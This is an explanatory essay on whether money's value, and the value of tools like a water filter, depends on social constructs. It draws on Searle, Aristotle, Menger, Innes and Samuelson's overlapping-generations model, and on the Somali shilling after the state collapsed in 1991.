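# Can the value of money and technology be defined without human social constructs?

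## What would it mean for value to exist without social constructs?

A social construct is something that exists, or has its features, because of what people jointly do, accept or expect. Money is the usual example. A banknote buys groceries because the grocer takes it, and the grocer takes it expecting suppliers and landlords to take it too. Some conclude from this that money is not real. Others agree that prices rest on convention but hold that something underneath them, such as labour, energy or the usefulness of a machine, has a value that convention did not create. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by "value" and what they want it to be independent of.

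The writer Alan Watts gave a well-known argument that money is not real. He compared the dollar to the inch, arguing that a country cannot run out of money any more than builders can run out of inches, and that the Great Depression came from confusion about a unit of measure. An opinion essay, The American Mind's *Magic Wands Go Brrr*, answers that money is a social technology and that technologies have effects. A company whose software fails has a real problem, even though people wrote the software. This is a good answer, but it shows only that money exists and has effects, and a real thing can still owe all its worth to human arrangements.

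### A banknote and a water filter

A ten-dollar note and a portable water filter of the kind hikers carry make the question easier to handle. The Federal Reserve's *How much does it cost to produce currency and coin?* puts the cost of the note's paper, ink, labour and direct overhead at 6.8 cents in 2025. The filter is a housing around a material full of very small holes. According to *About Water Treatment Options When Hiking, Camping, or Traveling*, from the CDC, the US public health agency, a filter with pores of one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) or smaller removes parasites from water, but not viruses and not all bacteria.

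Suppose every institution vanished overnight, including central banks, courts, shops and standards bodies, but people, rivers and personal belongings remained. A dollar bill would become a piece of printed paper that its holder could write on or use to start a fire. Gold did not back the bill even before then. Federal Reserve notes have not been redeemable in any commodity since 1933, and the U.S. Treasury's *Legal Tender Status* describes them as having "no value for themselves, but for what they will buy". A water filter would work as well as before, trapping parasites too large for its pores and making whoever drank the water less likely to fall ill.

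The filter is affected too, because its owner can no longer sell it for dollars or return it under warranty. The CDC tells hikers to check the label for either a pore size of one micron or smaller or a certification under NSF standard 53 or 58. The certification is an institutional fact, meaning it holds only because a community accepts certain rules, so it disappears with the institutions, while the pores stay the same size. The note might keep some of its power for a while if people went on accepting one another's notes out of habit, with no bank or law behind them. Removing the institutions is therefore a separate experiment from removing the expectations.

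### Kinds of value

In *The Wealth of Nations* (excerpted on The Victorian Web), Adam Smith distinguished two meanings of "value": exchange value, which is what a thing's owner can get for it in trade, and use value, which is what it does for whoever uses it. His examples were water, which is as useful as anything but buys almost nothing, and diamonds, which buy a great deal but have almost no use. Nearly all of the ten-dollar note's value is exchange value, because people's only important use for it is to spend it. The filter has both kinds of value. After the overnight collapse, it keeps its use value and might keep some exchange value, because a thirsty stranger could offer food for it.

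Economists usually use "real" value to mean value corrected for inflation, and the St. Louis Fed's *What Are Real Values, and How Are They Used?* (2023) defines it this way. The correction uses a price index, which tracks the general level of prices. In an example from the St. Louis Fed's *Adjusting for Inflation* (2023), the index rises from 100 in a base year to 105, which means inflation of 5 per cent. Ten dollars then buy what 10 ÷ 1.05, or about $9.52, bought in the base year. This calculation shows how money's purchasing power (the quantity of goods that a unit of money buys) has changed by comparing current prices with earlier ones. Real value in this sense could not exist in a world without prices, so the question about social constructs has to concern another kind of value.

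Ethicists also distinguish instrumental value, which a thing has as a means to something else, from final value, which it has for its own sake. Exchange value and use value are both normally instrumental: the hiker trades the note for a filter, uses the filter to get clean water, and drinks the water to stay healthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) sets out an argument, with roots in Aristotle, that such a chain must end somewhere. If each thing is good only because of what it leads to, something at the end must be good for its own sake. The argument leaves open whether that is health, pleasure or something else, and the philosopher Monroe Beardsley denied that the chain needs an end at all.

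Intrinsic value is value that depends only on what a thing is in itself. Philosophers long treated it as the same as final value, the value a thing has as an end. Christine Korsgaard argued in 1983 that this ran together two distinctions, one between ends and means and the other between value that rests on a thing's own properties and value that rests on its relations to other things. Her example was a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which people may value for its own sake but only because of the part it plays in their lives. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) give the example of a dress that people value because it belonged to Princess Diana. A family might similarly frame the first ten-dollar note it earned in a new country and value it for its own sake because of its history, so that another note with the same paper and ink would not do. A sceptic can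 answer that the framed note is only a means to remembering, so the example does not prove by itself that final value can depend on a thing's relations.

The size of the filter's pores is an intrinsic property, but its usefulness is not intrinsic value, because it depends on dirty water and on bodies that parasites can harm. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing whether a thing has intrinsic value by imagining it existing in complete isolation and asking whether its existence would be good. A filter alone in the universe would still have its pores, but it is hard to see what would be good about it.

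In finance, "intrinsic value" has a separate meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Money and Finance* (2018) explains that it is the value today of the money an asset will pay out in future, with later payments counting for less. A company share can have intrinsic value in this sense, but that value is a sum of money, so it presupposes money, the institution whose value is in question.

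### Two senses of "subjective"

People who call the value of money subjective often mean that it exists only because of what goes on in people's minds. This does not make the value of a banknote a matter of opinion, since a ten-dollar note will not cover a twenty-dollar bill, whatever the payer believes. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, the philosopher John Searle (1995) distinguishes these two senses of "subjective".

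The epistemic sense concerns knowledge and applies to judgements. "Rembrandt is a better artist than Rubens" is epistemically subjective because its truth depends on the attitudes of whoever makes or hears the judgement, while "Rembrandt lived in Amsterdam during the year 1632" is epistemically objective. The ontological sense concerns how a thing exists. A pain is ontologically subjective because it exists only if someone feels it, while a mountain is ontologically objective because it exists whether or not anyone perceives it. The two distinctions are independent, so an epistemically subjective judgement can be about ontologically objective things, as when someone says that Mount Everest is more beautiful than Mount Whitney. Someone who truly reports a pain in the lower back is stating an epistemically objective fact about something ontologically subjective.

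The statement that a certain note is worth ten dollars is like the statement about back pain (Searle uses a five-dollar bill). Chemical analysis of the paper would not reveal its value, and if nobody had ever treated anything as money, the fact would not exist. But people can still know the fact or get it wrong, and a cashier can correct a child who takes the note for a twenty. Unlike a pain, which exists if one person feels it, the note's value depends on many people's minds and hardly on any one person's. No single holder can make it worth twenty dollars by believing it is, or worthless by ceasing to believe in its value.

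Searle's rough test for whether a feature depends on observers is to ask whether it could exist if there had never been any human beings or other sentient beings. An object could have one-micron pores in such a world, but it could not be worth ten dollars. On his view it could not even be a filter, because objects have functions only relative to the purposes of users, though he acknowledges that many biologists and philosophers disagree. He adds, however, that people's attitudes are themselves part of the world, so it is a plain fact about people that they treat certain pieces of paper as money.

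Money already has "objective value" if the term means only that people can be right or wrong about its value. People who look for a value other than price want one that is ontologically independent of social constructs, and there are degrees of such independence.

### Four claims about independence

The phrase "without social constructs" can express at least four claims. The division below is meant to keep the arguments separate and does not match any standard philosophical classification.

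1. Value needs no institutions. A thing could have value in a world without laws, banks, offices or formal rules.
2. Value needs no shared attitudes or expectations. A thing could have value even if no two people agreed about it or counted on each other's behaviour.
3. Value needs no individual's wants or needs. A thing could have value even if it satisfied no desire and met no need of any being.
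4. Value needs no valuer of any kind. A thing could have value even if no being had ever judged, preferred or cared about anything.

Value could exist without formal institutions and still depend on shared attitudes. US law makes notes and coins a valid offer of payment for debts and taxes, but the U.S. Treasury points out that no federal statute obliges a private business to accept them for goods. The law therefore only partly explains why a grocer takes a banknote, and the grocer's expectations about other people explain much of the rest. Traders with no government might settle on shells by habit. Their shells would have exchange value without formal institutions, but would lose it as soon as the traders stopped expecting one another to take them. If institutions consist of what people jointly accept, as Searle holds, then a value that needs no shared attitudes needs no institutions either.

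The case of a castaway who has the filter shows how the second and third claims differ. The filter keeps the castaway well whatever anyone else thinks, so its use value seems to need no shared attitude. But if neither the castaway nor anyone else needed clean water, the filter would have no use value. Establishing the second claim for tools therefore does not by itself support the third.

Either of the last two claims can be true without the other. Rain is good for a seedling, which has needs but, as far as anyone can tell, judges and prefers nothing. If that counts as value, it is value without a valuer, though it still requires a being with needs. On another theory, a thing is beautiful if it would delight an ideal observer in ideal conditions. Such beauty need not serve anyone's wants or needs, but the theory explains it by reference to a possible valuer. *The Varieties of Intrinsic Value*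 (O'Neill, 1992) uses theories of this type to separate two meanings of "independent". A value is independent of valuers in the weak sense if it exists when none are present, and in the strong sense if one can say what it is without mentioning them.

The same two readings apply to users. A filter left in an empty mountain hut would still clean water for any hiker who came by, so it keeps its use value when no users are present. But we can't explain what that use value is without mentioning a user. Whether value can be *defined* without social constructs is a question about independence in the strong sense, and the filter example shows that value can survive in an empty world without being independent in that sense.

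O'Neill also warns against confusing the source of value with its object. A person may believe that all value comes from human attitudes and still want the rainforests to outlive humanity, since people can have attitudes about what happens after humanity is gone. Caring about a world without people is therefore no evidence for the fourth claim. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen make a similar distinction with chess. A move is legal because of its features and the position on the board, but those features count only because of the game's conventions. Similarly, a cashier checks a note's paper and printing before accepting it, but these matter only because of the currency's rules.

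### What "human" adds

The word "human" narrows each of the four claims, because other creatures have needs too. In O'Neill's example, a gardener who calls something "good for greenfly" may mean that it kills them, as detergent spray does, or that it makes them flourish, as a mild winter does. The second meaning involves no human interest. Similarly, a dog that drinks the hiker's filtered water avoids the parasites without knowing what a filter is. Such cases count against the view that all value depends on human wants, but they do not show that value could exist in a world with no living things. O'Neill also assumes, for the purposes of his argument, that only human persons are evaluating agents. Searle's test is stricter because it removes every sentient being.

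Something that is good for greenfly has relational value, which is value for a particular being, determined by how the thing affects that being's needs, ends or wants. Philosophers disagree about how relational value relates to what is good without qualification. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a villain's health is good for him, but one might deny that it is a good thing that he is healthy. Similarly, the gardener can know which winters are good for greenfly and see no reason to spare the insects.

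## Is money a thing, or a status that people give to things?

Aristotle gave two accounts of money, and most later theories resemble one or the other. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he asks how a builder and a shoemaker can exchange fairly when a house and a shoe are so unlike. They must compare the goods by a common measure. He thinks the true measure is need (some translators write "demand"), because people who did not need one another's goods would not trade, and money represents need by convention. If a house is worth five minae, a Greek unit of money, and a bed is worth one, then five beds equal a house. Aristotle connects the Greek word for money, *nomisma*, with *nomos*, meaning law. He concludes that money exists by law and not by nature, so people can change it and make it useless.

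In *Politics*, Aristotle traces money to trade between countries. Because many goods were hard to carry, people who imported what they lacked and exported their surplus agreed to use something useful in itself and easy to handle, such as iron or silver. At first they weighed the metal, and later they stamped it to avoid having to weigh it. He also reports the opposing view that coin is a sham because it becomes worthless as soon as its users switch to another commodity.

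The two accounts need not conflict. Peacock (2016), in *Aristotle on justice in exchange*, points out that the *Ethics* deals with exchange inside one community, where fairness holds the members together, while the *Politics* deals with long-distance trade, where the concern is convenience. Peacock also distinguishes conventions that people set up by explicit agreement, as Greek cities did with weights and measures, from those that develop unplanned, as many rules of a language do. Peacock argues that Aristotle meant the explicit kind, because he uses the same Greek phrases elsewhere for formal agreements.

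### Commodity or debt

Commodity theorists hold that money is a useful good that became the usual means of payment. In *On the Origins of Money* (1892), the Austrian economist Carl Menger argued that this required no agreement. If peoples in many places had founded money by law or treaty, he reasoned, they would have remembered such an important event, yet no trustworthy record of one survives. He based his own explanation on what he called saleableness, or how easily an owner can sell a good at short notice for close to the going price. Someone selling corn or cotton in an organised market loses a few pence at most, while someone who must suddenly sell astronomical instruments or Sanskrit manuscripts has to accept whatever price is offered.

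Suppose that A wants what B has, B wants what C has, and C wants what A has. No two of them can strike a bargain. But if A's goods are hard to sell, A can exchange them for something that more people want, such as salt, without needing it. A is then more likely to get B's goods, even if nobody yet thinks of salt as money. Menger supposed that a few shrewd traders did this first, that others copied their success, and that the practice became a habit. Precious metals became the usual money because many people wanted them as ornaments and because they are scarce, durable, divisible and cheap to transport for their value. Menger called money a "social, and not a state institution" in its origin, though states later improved it by stamping and standardising the metal.

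Credit theorists explain money in terms of debt. In Adam Smith's version of the barter story, a butcher who already has enough bread and beer will not sell meat to the baker or the brewer, who have nothing else to offer. Innes (1913), in *What is Money?*, replied that the butcher could accept an acknowledgement of debt instead. If the rest of the village honours such acknowledgements, the village has a currency without needing a special commodity. People can also use these acknowledgements to cancel their own debts. For example, if A owes B a hundred dollars and sells goods to C, C can pay with B's acknowledgement of an equal debt, which A can then give to B to settle what A owes.

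The credit theory of money treats a dollar as a unit for measuring debts. Innes wrote in *The Credit Theory of Money* (1914) that "the eye has never seen, nor the hand touched a dollar," and added that nobody has seen an ounce, a foot or an hour either. Alan Watts makes a similar point by comparing the dollar to the inch. Innes did not infer that money is unreal, and he considered a sound credit the most valuable kind of property. The sociologist Geoffrey Ingham defends a modern version of the theory, in which all money, whatever its form, consists of relations between debtors and creditors, and identifying money with objects is a category error.

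Innes had a good deal of historical evidence. Clay tablets from Babylonia, the oldest from the third millennium BC, record a quantity of grain, who handed it over, who received it and when, under the receiver's seal. In medieval England a buyer and a seller notched the amount of a debt on a hazel stick and split it so each kept half. The royal Exchequer paid its creditors with these tallies and took them back as taxes. Coins were a poor standard of weight. Early Roman coins that one scholar assigned to a pound of 273 grams weigh from 208 to 312 grams. In 1782 the same silver dollar counted as five shillings in Georgia and as thirty-two shillings and sixpence in South Carolina. Innes also corrected Smith's claim that dried cod had served as money in Newfoundland. The fishers sold their cod for credit, recorded in pounds, shillings and pence in the traders' books, and spent the credit on supplies.

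This evidence is strong against the idea that a unit of money was always a weight of metal, but it is weaker support for the claim that "credit and credit alone is money". Innes could show that Babylonians wrote down debts, but he inferred that the tablets passed from hand to hand. Keynes (1914), in *Review of A. Mitchell Innes, What is Money?*, rated Innes higher as a historian than as a theorist. Coins often passed for more than their metal was worth, and Innes took this premium as proof that the metal did not matter, a conclusion the blog Moneyness (2018) accepts only "to some extent". The premium shows that metal does not account for all of a coin's value. But Innes also wrote that coins cannot circulate for less than their metal is worth, because people would melt them down, so even on his account the metal sets a minimum value.

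The commodity theory has its own historical problem. In *Barter and Economic Disintegration*, the anthropologist Humphrey (1985) concluded that "no example of a barter economy, pure and simple, has ever been described". *The Myth of the Barter Economy* quotes this conclusion together with the further point that nobody has described money emerging from such an economy. *On the invention of money*, by the anthropologist David Graeber, lists what observers found in communities without money, including competitive gift-giving and communal stockpiling. Barter is common, though. In *Barter as a Universal Mode of Exchange*, Chapman quotes two earlier anthropologists, Thurnwald, who wrote that even hunters and gatherers regularly bartered, and Herskovits, who wrote that barter was by far the most prevalent form of exchange in societies without writing.

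Both findings can be true, since people may share and give gifts at home while bartering with outsiders. Graeber's point concerns dealings within one community, whereas Aristotle placed the origin of money in trade between countries. The ethnography is therefore stronger evidence against Smith's story of the village butcher than against a market among strangers, where Menger's mechanism could still have worked. But Menger mainly reconstructed what self-interested traders would do, and he observed no people going through the whole process.

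The main objection to the credit theory is that most debts are not money. A handwritten promise to a neighbour is a debt, but no shop will take it. *Cryptocurrency* (Passinsky, 2024) notes that Graeber conceded that private promises cannot grow into a full currency, because a stranger can't tell whether the signature is genuine or the signer able to pay. State theorists such as Georg Friedrich Knapp answer that a government's promises can circulate because it accepts them for taxes. Innes used the same idea to argue that the issuer of an irredeemable note owes its holder release from a tax debt. This explains government money, but it also means that something besides debt turns some debts into money. The economist Tony Lawson generalises the objection, arguing that neither a commodity nor a credit is money until a society has given it that position. According to Just Money's *Current Scholarship*,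 Ingham replies that the line between a credit as such and a credit positioned as money cannot be sustained, and that Lawson's theory has more in common with his own than Lawson allows.

Ingham regards the two theories as incompatible, according to Central Banking's *Book notes*. Passinsky combines them because bitcoin fits neither. A bitcoin is not material and has no use apart from exchange, so it is not a commodity in the usual sense. But like a thing, it comes into existence at a certain time and passes from owner to owner, so it is not just a relation between debtor and creditor either. Passinsky proposes that every piece of money has a matter, which may be metal, paper or data, and a form, which is a claim on other people. On this proposal, metal and data can both be money, and the form they share comes from people.

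### The rule "X counts as Y in C"

John Searle tries to explain exactly what people contribute, in a theory that Hindriks sets out in *The Social Ontology of Money*. Searle begins with a rule of the form "X counts as Y in C", where X describes an item, Y is a status and C is the setting where the rule applies. In his example, X is any bill that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing issues, Y is money and C is the United States. The Bureau actually prints the bills and the Federal Reserve issues them, but this doesn't affect the form of the rule. Searle calls such a rule constitutive because it creates the status it mentions.

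The rule is in force only if people collectively accept it, and writing it down is not enough. Accepting it can simply mean going along with it. Someone who thinks the dollar is a bad currency still accepts the rule in this sense by earning and spending dollars.

The status brings rights and duties, which Searle calls deontic powers. For example, if something is your property, others may not take it without your permission, and a police officer has a duty to prevent and solve crimes. Money's status consists of the power to buy, pay and settle debts. The paper and ink of a ten-dollar note don't enable it to settle a debt in the way that a filter's pores enable it to trap parasites. On Searle's theory, the note can settle a debt because of its status.

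The philosopher Uskali Mäki objects that a rule about American bills describes one currency and does not define money. Hindriks responds by dividing the rule into a base rule, which specifies the things that qualify as money, such as certain printed papers in one country, and a status rule, which specifies the powers those things have. Base rules differ between currencies, but the status rule is the same for all of them and defines money itself.

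In 2003 the philosopher Barry Smith raised a more damaging objection. Searle had written in 1995 that money must take some physical form, and he had treated electronic money as a status that people impose on "a blip on a computer disk". Smith answered that the blip is only a record of money. If a bank copies its accounts onto a second disk, it has twice as many blips but no more deposits. Searle accepted the criticism and now holds that, with electronic money, people impose the status on nothing at all, which leaves his formula without an X. Hindriks finds this mysterious, because it is unclear what has the powers, or how money with no physical reality can make anything happen.

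The objection succeeds against Searle's formula. It is much weaker against his claim that money depends on collective acceptance, because people can pay rent from a bank balance only where landlords and banks treat it as payment.

### When an official currency stops working

Hindriks and Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, define an institution as a set of rules in equilibrium. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by acting differently as long as the others carry on. Where everyone drives on the right, each driver has good reason to do the same, and the rule "keep right" describes what they do. Traffic lights, uniforms and wedding rings help people settle on the same pattern by signalling what to expect.

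Money works in the same way. Each trader prefers to accept a certain item as payment if others accept it, and expects that they will. These expectations reinforce one another, since a seller who expects others to take notes will take them too. A government's declaration that certain notes are money is a signal that makes one pattern stand out. Guala holds that such a declaration is neither necessary nor sufficient. People could settle on silver without one, and a government could declare a currency that nobody uses.

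The two approaches differ on whether an official currency ruined by hyperinflation is still money. Suppose prices rise so fast that the notes become worthless and people start paying one another in something else. The notes are still the official currency, and most people would still call them money. By Searle's rule, they remain money as long as people accept that such notes have the status of money, but for Guala they have stopped being money because they no longer perform the functions of money.

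The way people ordinarily talk about man-made objects favours Searle here. Passinsky points out that a chopstick used only as a hair decoration is still a chopstick. Similarly, a note might remain money when nobody spends it, as when some Germans used theirs as wallpaper after the First World War. But a court might still accept such notes as full payment of an old debt while a baker refuses them. The notes would then keep some of the rights that Searle describes but lose the use that Guala describes, although the two normally go together. Whether to define money by those rights or by that use is partly a choice of words. For a question about value, Guala's test is more useful, because a government can preserve a note's official status by decree without preserving its purchasing power.

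### Incentives, abstractions and powers

J. P. Smit, Filip Buekens and Stan du Plessis try to explain institutional objects, including money, without appealing to statuses. They hold that an institutional object is an ordinary object towards which people have incentives to act in certain ways, where an incentive is any reason for action, whatever its source. Money is then whatever people have an incentive to acquire so that they can exchange it or hand it on. They reduce talk of rights and duties to what people are disposed to do. On their account, preferences therefore back all money, so there is no deep difference between commodity money, made of a good that people would want anyway, and fiat money, which has almost no other use and which its issuer does not promise to exchange for a commodity.

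They also claim that money is never a physical thing. If people had perfect memories, they could trade without notes, coins or ledgers, just as players with perfect memories could play chess without a board. They imagine a prison whose honest inmates use cigarettes as money and remember everything. A guard takes five cigarettes from one inmate to punish him, and the others decide to treat him as if he still had them. They conclude from this example that he has lost cigarettes but no money, so the cigarettes were only a record, and money itself is a position on an abstract numerical scale.

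Hindriks is not persuaded. The man would have lost money if the inmates had been less honest or more forgetful. An object that people use can be real even if they could manage without it, just as a wooden chessboard is a chessboard even if some players don't need one. Another problem is that money can set off a bank run or a recession, and it is hard to see how a position on a numerical scale could do so. Hindriks allows that money always involves numbers, but so does a rosary, which has countable beads without being a number.

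He gives more weight to the political philosopher G. A. Cohen's proposal that money is a power people have. A security guard will stop someone who walks out of a department store with a sweater unless they have paid for it. Cohen concludes that money removes interference its owner would otherwise face, like a ticket that lets a passenger stay on a train. The view handles electronic money well, because the bank's records represent how much purchasing power each customer has, and a payment reduces one person's power while increasing another's. It also fits the fact that money has effects, since what people are able to do affects what happens.

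The view that money is always a power of a person runs into trouble with the case of a would-be hermit. Before leaving the city, he throws all his cash into the air in the main square and announces that it belongs to whoever catches it. While the notes are in the air, nobody owns them or has the power they confer, yet they still seem to be money. Hindriks therefore settles on a mixed view, in which money is sometimes a physical object, as with cash, and sometimes a power of a person, as with a bank balance. This view is less simple, and philosophers who want one account for all money will dislike it. But it accommodates both the hermit's notes and Smith's electronic money, while neither the purely physical nor the purely personal view can accommodate both.

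### Social facts that nobody has noticed

The philosophers Amie Thomasson and Muhammad Ali Khalidi argue that many social facts exist whether or not people accept them, contrary to what Searle's picture suggests. If prices in a town rise by 2 per cent a year for a decade, a fixed rent buys the landlord less each year, and borrowers gain at lenders' expense. This happens even if the town keeps no price statistics, has no word for inflation, and every resident blames bad harvests or greedy shopkeepers. Similarly, an economy can be in recession before anyone has the concept of a recession, and economists can discover this afterwards.

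Innes describes a similar case. Kings of France issued money that they believed to be strong, and soon had to admit that it had mysteriously become weak. By his account, they and their subjects blamed the fall in the value of money on the rising price of precious metals, when the fall had caused the rise. Whether or not Innes was right about the cause, the money lost purchasing power even though the kings did not understand why.

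Khalidi classifies social kinds by the attitudes people must have for them to exist. On his account, a recession can occur without anyone having an attitude towards recessions. Money requires people to have certain attitudes towards money in general, but not towards each piece of it, so a banknote that falls unseen behind the printing press can still be money. Being a prime minister requires more, because people must recognise the particular person as holding the office.

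Unnoticed inflation therefore still depends on people's attitudes. Prices rise only where people set prices and accept payment, and those activities depend on what they expect of one another. The town's residents have beliefs about money even though they have none about inflation. It is harder to say whether money could exist before anyone had a concept of it. Menger's traders might all have accepted salt for years in order to pass it on before anyone noticed that it had become different from other goods. If money is whatever works as money, salt was already money during those years, but if people must also recognize its status as money, it became money only once the traders began to treat it as the thing one pays with.

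### Can there be money without shared attitudes?

In all of these theories, money requires attitudes that depend on other people, but the theories differ over what those attitudes must be. For Searle, people must accept a common rule. Innes replaced a general agreement about gold and silver with "a general sense of the sanctity of an obligation", which is itself a shared attitude. Menger requires the least. His first trader to take salt needs only to believe that many people want it as food. At that stage, salt is only a popular good. It becomes a medium of exchange when people regularly accept it in order to pass it on, and each person then depends on others being willing to take it.

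The incentive theory still relies on social expectations, although it may seem to avoid them. If a ruler demands ten clay tokens a year from every household and jails those who cannot hand them over, each household has a reason to acquire tokens, whatever its neighbours think of the ruler or the clay. But it will sell grain for tokens only because it expects the collector to accept them, and it can buy grain with spare tokens only because its neighbours face the same demand. The tokens' value is therefore a social construct, because it depends on the households having compatible expectations, even if they share no opinion of the currency and feel no loyalty to it.

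Money could therefore exist without formal institutions if Menger or the equilibrium theorists are right, but under every theory discussed here it depends on people's expectations of one another. The metal in a coin is useful without those expectations. The last person alive could hammer a silver coin into a spoon, but could not spend the coin because nobody would be left to accept it.

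## Why does a token with no use of its own buy anything?

People accept a banknote, even though they don't want the paper itself, because they expect someone else to accept it from them. In *An exact consumption-loan model of interest* (1958), the economist Paul Samuelson showed how this can work as long as there is never a last person to accept it.

### Ten loaves and a painted pebble

On an imaginary island, people live for two periods, youth and old age, and there are always as many old people as young ones. Each young person has ten loaves of bread, which spoil before old age. The old have no bread, but each holds one token, a painted pebble with no use of its own. Everyone would rather eat five loaves in each period than ten in the first and none in the second, but the young have no way to save. They cannot lend bread to the old, who will be dead when the loan falls due, or to each other,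 because all of them want to save.

Suppose a young woman with ten loaves expects the next generation to give five loaves for a pebble. She buys one for five loaves so that she can eat five now and five later, rather than eat ten now and go hungry later. The next generation expects the same of the one after it, so it buys her pebble for five loaves, as she expected. Suppose instead that she expects the next generation to give nothing for a pebble. She then has no reason to buy one, so she keeps all ten loaves. Her successors reason the same way, and again everyone's expectation comes true. "A pebble buys five loaves" and "a pebble buys nothing" are both equilibria, because no one in either case can do better by changing only their own choice.

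The pebbles are identical in the two cases, so a chemist could not tell which kind of island one came from. Facts about the pebbles, the bread and other ways of saving can rule out the five-loaf price, but they cannot bring it about. The price would not last if the paint washed off in the rain, or if anyone could paint another pebble in a minute. *Money*, a textbook chapter by Hornstein and Krusell, shows that a token cannot have value in this kind of model if people have as much in old age as in youth, and that a good enough alternative way of saving can also make it worthless.

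A token can also lose its value gradually. Give each old person two loaves of their own, and suppose, as Hornstein and Krusell do, that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of what people eat, so that each extra loaf adds less than the one before. If a pebble buys *p* loaves now, and the young are to be willing to buy all the pebbles, the price in the next period must be

*p*′ = 2*p* ÷ (10 − 2*p*).

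If the pebble's price starts at four loaves, it stays there for ever, since 8 ÷ 2 = 4. If it starts at three, it falls to 1.5, then 0.43, then 0.09, and keeps falling towards zero. Nobody on this path makes a mistake. Those who pay three loaves know that they will get back only 1.5, and they accept the loss because they would otherwise have just two loaves in old age. The pebble becomes worthless although nobody has made any more pebbles. In theory, then, Milton Friedman was wrong to say that inflation is always a monetary phenomenon, though Hornstein and Krusell leave open whether this happens in practice.

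The chain also depends on having no known end. If the islanders knew when the world would end, the last young people would refuse pebbles because they could never spend them. The generation before would foresee this and refuse them too, and so on back to the present. The economics blog Uneasy Money concludes from this kind of reasoning that a pure medium of exchange is sensitive to sudden changes in expectations.

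*The Role of Overlapping-Generations Models in Monetary Economics* calls Samuelson's model inadequate as a model of money because its token only stores value, whereas money is distinguished by its use in trade. Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright built a different model around trade, in which people meet in random pairs and seldom want each other's goods. Luther and White explain in *Positively Valued Fiat Money after the Sovereign Disappears* that a useless token circulates among these traders if they all believe others will accept it, and does not if none of them believe it. So the two outcomes do not depend on Samuelson's setting. The blog Moneyness (2012) also objects that Samuelson never dealt with the enormous amount of coordination his scheme requires between generations. The objection is fair, because he showed that a price can last once people expect it but did not explain how they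 come to expect it.

### A tax payable in tokens

A ruler can give a token value by offering to accept it for taxes. Suppose the ruler demands one loaf from each young person but will take a pebble instead. If pebbles bought nothing, a young man could buy one from an old man for half a loaf, pay his tax with it and save half a loaf. Other taxpayers would outbid him until a pebble cost about a loaf, so pebbles cannot be worthless in equilibrium. Because the next generation of taxpayers will also want pebbles, the young value them as savings for old age and bid the price up further. If each young person has nine loaves left after tax and splits them evenly between youth and old age, a pebble costs 4.5 loaves. Everybody then pays the tax in bread because a loaf is cheaper than a pebble, but the ruler's offer still keeps pebbles from being worthless.

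Obstfeld and Rogoff (2021), in *Revisiting speculative hyperinflations in monetary models*, prove a similar result for a government that promises to buy back its currency for a small quantity of goods. The promise also prevents the gradual slide in price. If the government will always give half a loaf for a pebble, the price cannot fall to 0.43. The earlier prices of 1.5 and three made sense only if the price later fell to 0.43, so they cannot occur either. Even a small chance of a small payment is enough.

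The economist John Cochrane objects that people might all sell their money to the government one day and go back to barter. Obstfeld and Rogoff reply that any young person could then profit by offering the old slightly more than the government does, and selling the token to the government later, when she needs the bread more. They concede that a collapse remains possible in theory if money is useful only when others hold it, but they consider it unrealistic, partly because a government can insist on being paid in its own currency. Starr (1974), in *The Price of Money in a Pure Exchange Monetary Economy with Taxation*, studied how taxes can keep money from becoming worthless in an economy with a last date. A token that settles a tax bill on the last day is worth something on that day, and therefore on the day before.

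The ruler in the example set the tax in bread, but governments today usually set taxes in their own currency, which supports the currency less firmly. A tax of one pebble makes people want pebbles, but it doesn't determine how much bread a pebble buys. *The Tax-Foundation Theory of Fiat Money* (Goldberg 2009) proves that a government can often keep its money in circulation by accepting it for taxes, even while it issues more and the money loses value. In *The Legal Construction of Value*, the legal scholar Roy Kreitner argues that a tax does set a minimum value, because tokens cannot be worth less than the effort of acquiring enough of them to pay it. But that effort is small if the ruler hands out pebbles freely.

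Bylund (2026) argues in *Is It Money Because It Is Redeemed in Tax Payments?* that tax liabilities are neither sufficient nor necessary to make something money. The island example supports the claim that they are not necessary, since pebbles can buy five loaves there with no tax at all. It only partly supports the claim that they are not sufficient. A tax can guarantee that pebbles are worth something to taxpayers, but not that people will use them for every purchase. The effect of a tax also depends on expectations, because the islanders must believe that the ruler will still be collecting it when they are old.

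### The Somali shilling after 1991

Luther and White distinguish three possible supports for paper money: legal-tender law, the government's acceptance of the notes for taxes, and a history of people accepting them. Most currencies have all three, so it is hard to tell which one matters. In Somalia the first two disappeared in January 1991, when rebels overran the capital, President Siad Barre fled, and the state and its central bank collapsed. But people kept using the central bank's notes. On 31 March 1992 one US dollar exchanged for 3,800 shillings, which made the largest note, of 1,000 shillings, worth about 26 cents. Somalis often made large payments in foreign currency and gave change in shillings, while small businesses, market traders and poorer people kept using shillings for most things.

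Two regional governments complicate the case. Somaliland, in the north-west, may have supported the shilling between its declaration of independence in May 1991 and the end of January 1995, when it withdrew the notes' legal-tender status. Puntland, in the north-east, may have supported it from August 1998. Luther and White therefore rest their argument on the periods when neither did, the first months of 1991 and the three and a half years from January 1995. They attribute the shilling's continued use to inertia. Every trader had seen others accept shillings the day before and had no reason to be the first to stop, and no alternative was equally obvious to everyone. They think the state was probably needed to launch the currency, because the national bank introduced the notes in 1962 by exchanging them one for one for an older currency that people already trusted.

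This is good evidence that a currency can outlive the law behind it. It is weaker evidence that holders weren't relying on any government, because they may have hoped a future one would honour the notes. The exchange rate alone is not enough to tell whether people accepted the notes out of that hope or out of habit.

The collapse of the state did change how much the notes would buy. With no authority to stop them, warlords and businessmen hired foreign printers to make more. One faction leader ordered about 165 billion shillings from a company in Ottawa in 1996, and Luther and White cite an estimate of 481 billion unofficial shillings in total. Luther (2015), in *The monetary mechanism of stateless Somalia*, reports that the value of the largest note fell from 30 US cents in 1991 to 3 cents in 2008, and that its purchasing power eventually settled at the cost of producing another one. Anyone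 who can print and import a note for 3 cents and spend it for 30 makes 27 cents, and can profit by ordering more until the gap closes. Mubarak (2002), in *A Case of Private Supply of Money in Stateless Somalia*, also observed that imports of new notes slowed as their cost approached their exchange value.

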